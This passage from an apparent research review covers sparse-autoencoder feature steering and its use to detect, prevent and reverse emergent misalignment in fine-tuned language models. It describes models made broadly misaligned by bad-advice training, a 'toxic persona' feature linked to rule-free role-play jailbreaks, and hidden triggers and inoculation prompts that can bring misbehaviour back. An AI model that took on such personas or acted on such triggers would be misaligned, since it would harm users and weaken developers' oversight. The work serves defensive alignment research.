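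The judge may also favour some methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers used to train the fine-tuned models and then graded the results, so those models might get credit for imitating its style. The judge also missed some indirect effects of steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature labelled "spain", the model wrote a program with a comment and output in Spanish. When they strengthened a "cavalry" feature, it rewrote a sentence about a chicken as one about a horse. The judge scored both answers 0 on whether they included the concept. Such mistakes probably lower the scores for steering more than those for prompting, because a prompted model tends to name the concept explicitly.

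Jørgensen and Hansen compared the judge's ratings with those of a small group of Danish students. The students rated somewhat higher on some measures. The comparison showed no clear sign that the judge was biased towards particular methods, but the group was too small to rule this out.

AXBENCH rewards behaviour that few developers want. When asked to name a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school, a model with its dinosaur feature turned up suggested "Jurassic Jigs" and "Dino-Mites". The answer scored 1.5 out of 2 on the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

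A real product is more likely to need a change that applies only to some requests, or several changes at once, and AXBENCH tests neither. It also limits answers to 128 tokens, which is too short to catch the endless answers that Raj found.

AXBENCH's instructions do not include jailbreaks, so prompting's lead there may not hold for a developer whose users are trying to get around the rules.

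## Using features to guide fine-tuning

Developers can combine editing activations with fine-tuning. They can use features to find out what fine-tuning changed, or to stop it from changing certain things. They can also train a model to adjust labelled features instead of its weights. Most experiments of this kind concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general.

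### Finding the features that fine-tuning changed

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models misbehaved on unrelated questions. To find out why, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, and narrowed the features down in three steps:

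1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They turned up each of these features in the original model by the same amount, and kept the 40 that had the strongest effect on misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the 10 features that caused the most misalignment at that strength.

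Turning up any of the ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning them down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents, and in chats it is especially active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

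Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this tendency because imitating them makes bad advice more probable. They tested part of this explanation by turning up the toxic persona feature in the model before any fine-tuning. This lowered the loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones.

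The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. It was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard prompts until 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. But the team already knew which feature to watch. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th. An auditor who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have had to pick it out of a long list.

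In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject alone would cancel out. They then read the labels of the 200 features that rose most in each subject and picked candidates that seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks or manipulation. Only 25 of the 126 candidates caused misalignment when turned up, and how much a feature had risen did not predict whether it would. Turning up the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

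The labels were still useful. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with random features from the same lists. These caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the candidate features.

Controlling this behaviour doesn't require an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned ones. Adding this difference made a model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models better behaved. The SAE was mainly useful for dividing the change into parts with different effects. For example, turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they give no figures.

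The list of features is also an incomplete diagnosis. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour, and a change to a concept missing from the dictionary might not appear in the list.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Wang and colleagues then used ordinary fine-tuning to correct the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four make 140.) Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single borderline case. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

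The features were not used to choose this data, and secure code would have been an obvious remedy without them. But the features did help to check the result. After the training on health advice, the toxic persona feature was less active but had not returned to its original level. With longer retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A low score on the standard prompts is not enough to show that the model has recovered, because Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers after similar retraining.

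Retraining does not always work this well. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), training on harmless answers lowered the misalignment score of a Gemma 3 4B model from 70.7 to 40.8, and subtracting a steering vector lowered it less.

Steering with SAE features was more effective in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature related to the assistant's description of its role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always good at suppressing it, so a developer has to test each feature in both directions.

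### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts before the misbehaviour develops. The developer chooses some unwanted directions and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation becomes

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

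Later layers then receive nothing along these directions. The edit also affects what earlier layers learn. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $h'$, the gradient at $h$ is $(I - VV^\top)g$, which has no component along the removed directions. Training therefore does not push the earlier layers to write more along them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using plain directions. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences between the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four subjects and extracted the directions they had in common.

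Removing these directions while fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the task, and its score for giving bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Part of this drop was inevitable, because Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to measure both the task and the broader misbehaviour, so a method that made every answer more careful would also lower the task score. The experiment therefore can't show how much the method would interfere with learning a legitimate task.

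Timing also mattered, as removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the model's misalignment. Another variant left the activations alone and stopped the weights from changing along the chosen directions. It had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without it. This is probably because the existing weights already write along those directions, so the model can write more along them by changing the inputs to those weights. However, the two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

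### Penalising SAE features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use SAE features in a milder constraint. They first let a copy of Llama 3.1 8B become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then looked for features at layer 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy, and chose 20. To train a new model without the misbehaviour, they added a penalty to its usual loss:

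$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is feature $k$'s value in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its value in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has a value of 2 in the original model, raising it to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while keeping it at 2 or lowering it to 1.5 adds nothing.

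Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised increases in the features found with financial advice while training models on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, success at the trained task fell by a relative 4.1%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This suggests that a model can still learn a narrow task under a constraint, even when the task is to give bad advice. Their result may differ from Nadaf's because they penalised only increases instead of removing directions completely, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

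Choosing features by their causal effect was important. Penalising random features, or those whose activation had changed the most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

Penalising an incomplete set of features suppresses misalignment only at first. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing every layer after layer 20 did not prevent this, but replacing the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's during answer generation eliminated the misalignment. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from other directions at or before that layer. A new search found more features there that affected misalignment, and penalising both sets together kept it consistently lower.

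BLOCK-EM doesn't show whether SAE features are better than plain directions for this purpose, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not apply the same penalty to a difference in means. Nadaf prevented the misbehaviour completely without an SAE, but with a much greater measured loss in task performance.

### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To stop a model from becoming malicious, a developer steers it *towards* malice throughout fine-tuning and removes the steering afterwards. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

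A simple model shows why this can work. Let $a$ be how far the model's own activation extends along the trait's direction, starting at 0, and let $\epsilon$ be the amount that the developer adds. Suppose the training answers are most probable when the total is 1, so the loss is

$$(a + \epsilon - 1)^2$$

Training then moves $a$ to $1 - \epsilon$, and that is what remains once the developer stops adding the vector:

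| Amount added during training | Trait left after training |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

If the developer adds nothing, training changes the weights to produce the trait. If the developer adds exactly enough, training doesn't push the weights toward the trait, and if the developer adds more, it pushes the model away from the trait. Wang and colleagues found that turning up the toxic persona feature lowers the loss on bad advice, which fits this explanation.

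The first row of the table shows why the sign matters. Subtracting the unwanted direction during training makes the weights change more to compensate. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering in more detail, mostly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Without steering, the trained model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice. Adding the persona vector at one layer during training reduced this to 33.3. On a milder version of the data, the same method reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

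They also measured the gradient along the trait's direction. Ordinary training pushed the activation further towards malice, and adding the vector reversed the push, as in the last row of the table. Forcing this part of the gradient to have one sign made the model learn more of the trait, and forcing it to have the other made the model learn less, as expected. But removing this part weakened the protection without eliminating it, so the simple model is only part of the explanation.

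A poorly chosen vector gives almost no protection. With a random vector of the same length, the model became 98% as malicious as it otherwise would have, and with a vector for sycophancy, 95% as malicious. The developer therefore has to know in advance which trait the data might teach and find a vector that matches it.

Even the right vector can interfere with what the developer wants to teach. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether the model could still learn this harmless habit. It used capitals 99.4% of the time without protective steering but only 50.8% with it. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice, but also the capitals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that models trained this way might also no longer refuse harmful requests, which earlier work had not tested.

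A prompt can provide similar protection without access to activations. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. In the main test by Grant and colleagues, this reduced the malice score to 31.6, about as well as the vector did. The vector was much better at removing malice that the model had already learned. When the researchers continued training a malicious model on malicious data, preventative steering lowered its score by 61 points and the prompts lowered it by 0.7, both compared with unprotected training.

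Inoculation prompts can also become triggers after training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that protected best against misbehaviour were also the best at bringing it back when someone used them after training.

These persona vectors were all plain differences in means. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did at the same level of success on the trained task. But the two methods differ in how they train the model as well as in where their directions come from, so the result doesn't show that SAE features would make better vectors for preventative steering.

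### Training a network to set SAE features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, freeze the language model and train a network to steer it. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), reads the activation $h$ at one layer and calculates how much to change each SAE feature:

$$u = W_a h + b_a, \qquad v = \mathrm{sign}(u) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(|u| - \tau)$$

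The network leaves a feature unchanged if its entry in $u$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and otherwise raises or lowers the feature's value. The SAE's decoder converts these changes into a vector and adds it to the activation. This vector can differ from token to token. The network is small compared with the language model, but $W_a$ has as many entries as the SAE's encoder matrix.

Despite the method's name, Ferrao and colleagues train this network on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. They use SimPO, a method related to direct preference optimisation that raises the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These are the results for the chat versions of Gemma 2:

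| Model | Training | Preference loss | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 6.99 | 30.11% | 53.45% |
| 2B | Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.28% | 4.40% |
| 2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 41.95% | 7.05% |
| 9B | None | 6.09 | 33.86% | 75.73% |
| 9B | Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.24% | 77.78% |
| 9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 43.69% | 0.00% |

The network learned the preferences about as well as full fine-tuning did, but it destroyed the larger model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. The gains on MMLU may partly reflect better formatting, since the untrained models scored suspiciously close to the 25% expected from guessing.

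Ferrao and colleagues intend FSRL as a way to study preference training, not as a replacement for it. They used a language model to sort the SAE features by their labels into groups, including one for style, such as lists, punctuation and markdown, and one for alignment, such as honesty, safety and ethics. They then stopped the network from changing the features in one group and measured how much the preference loss worsened.

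| Features left unchanged | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, most of the improvement disappeared without the style features, while removing the alignment features made little difference. The gap was smaller in the 9B model, but the style features still mattered more, even though there were fewer of them. The network seems to have learned that well-presented answers tend to be preferred. If so, training on preference data may teach a model more about presentation than about honesty.

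The result depends on the labels, and the sorting was less reliable for the alignment features. Its agreement with human judgements was as low as 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This score measures only how well the labels were sorted, not whether they describe the features correctly. The network can also change a concept that has no feature of its own, by combining many other features whose directions add up to roughly the right vector. If the dictionary had no good feature for honesty, some of the change attributed to style could be an approximation of honesty.

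It is also unclear how closely FSRL imitates ordinary preference training. In the 9B model, full fine-tuning slightly improved the mathematics score that FSRL reduced to zero, so the two methods must have changed the model in different ways. Full fine-tuning might rely less on style, or it might rely on style just as much without lowering the mathematics score.

Ferrao and colleagues found that fixed steering vectors could not lower the preference loss as far as their network did. This shows that varying the edit from token to token helps, but it doesn't show that the SAE helped. A fairer comparison would be to train a network of similar size to edit the activations directly, much as Adila and colleagues did for other tasks.
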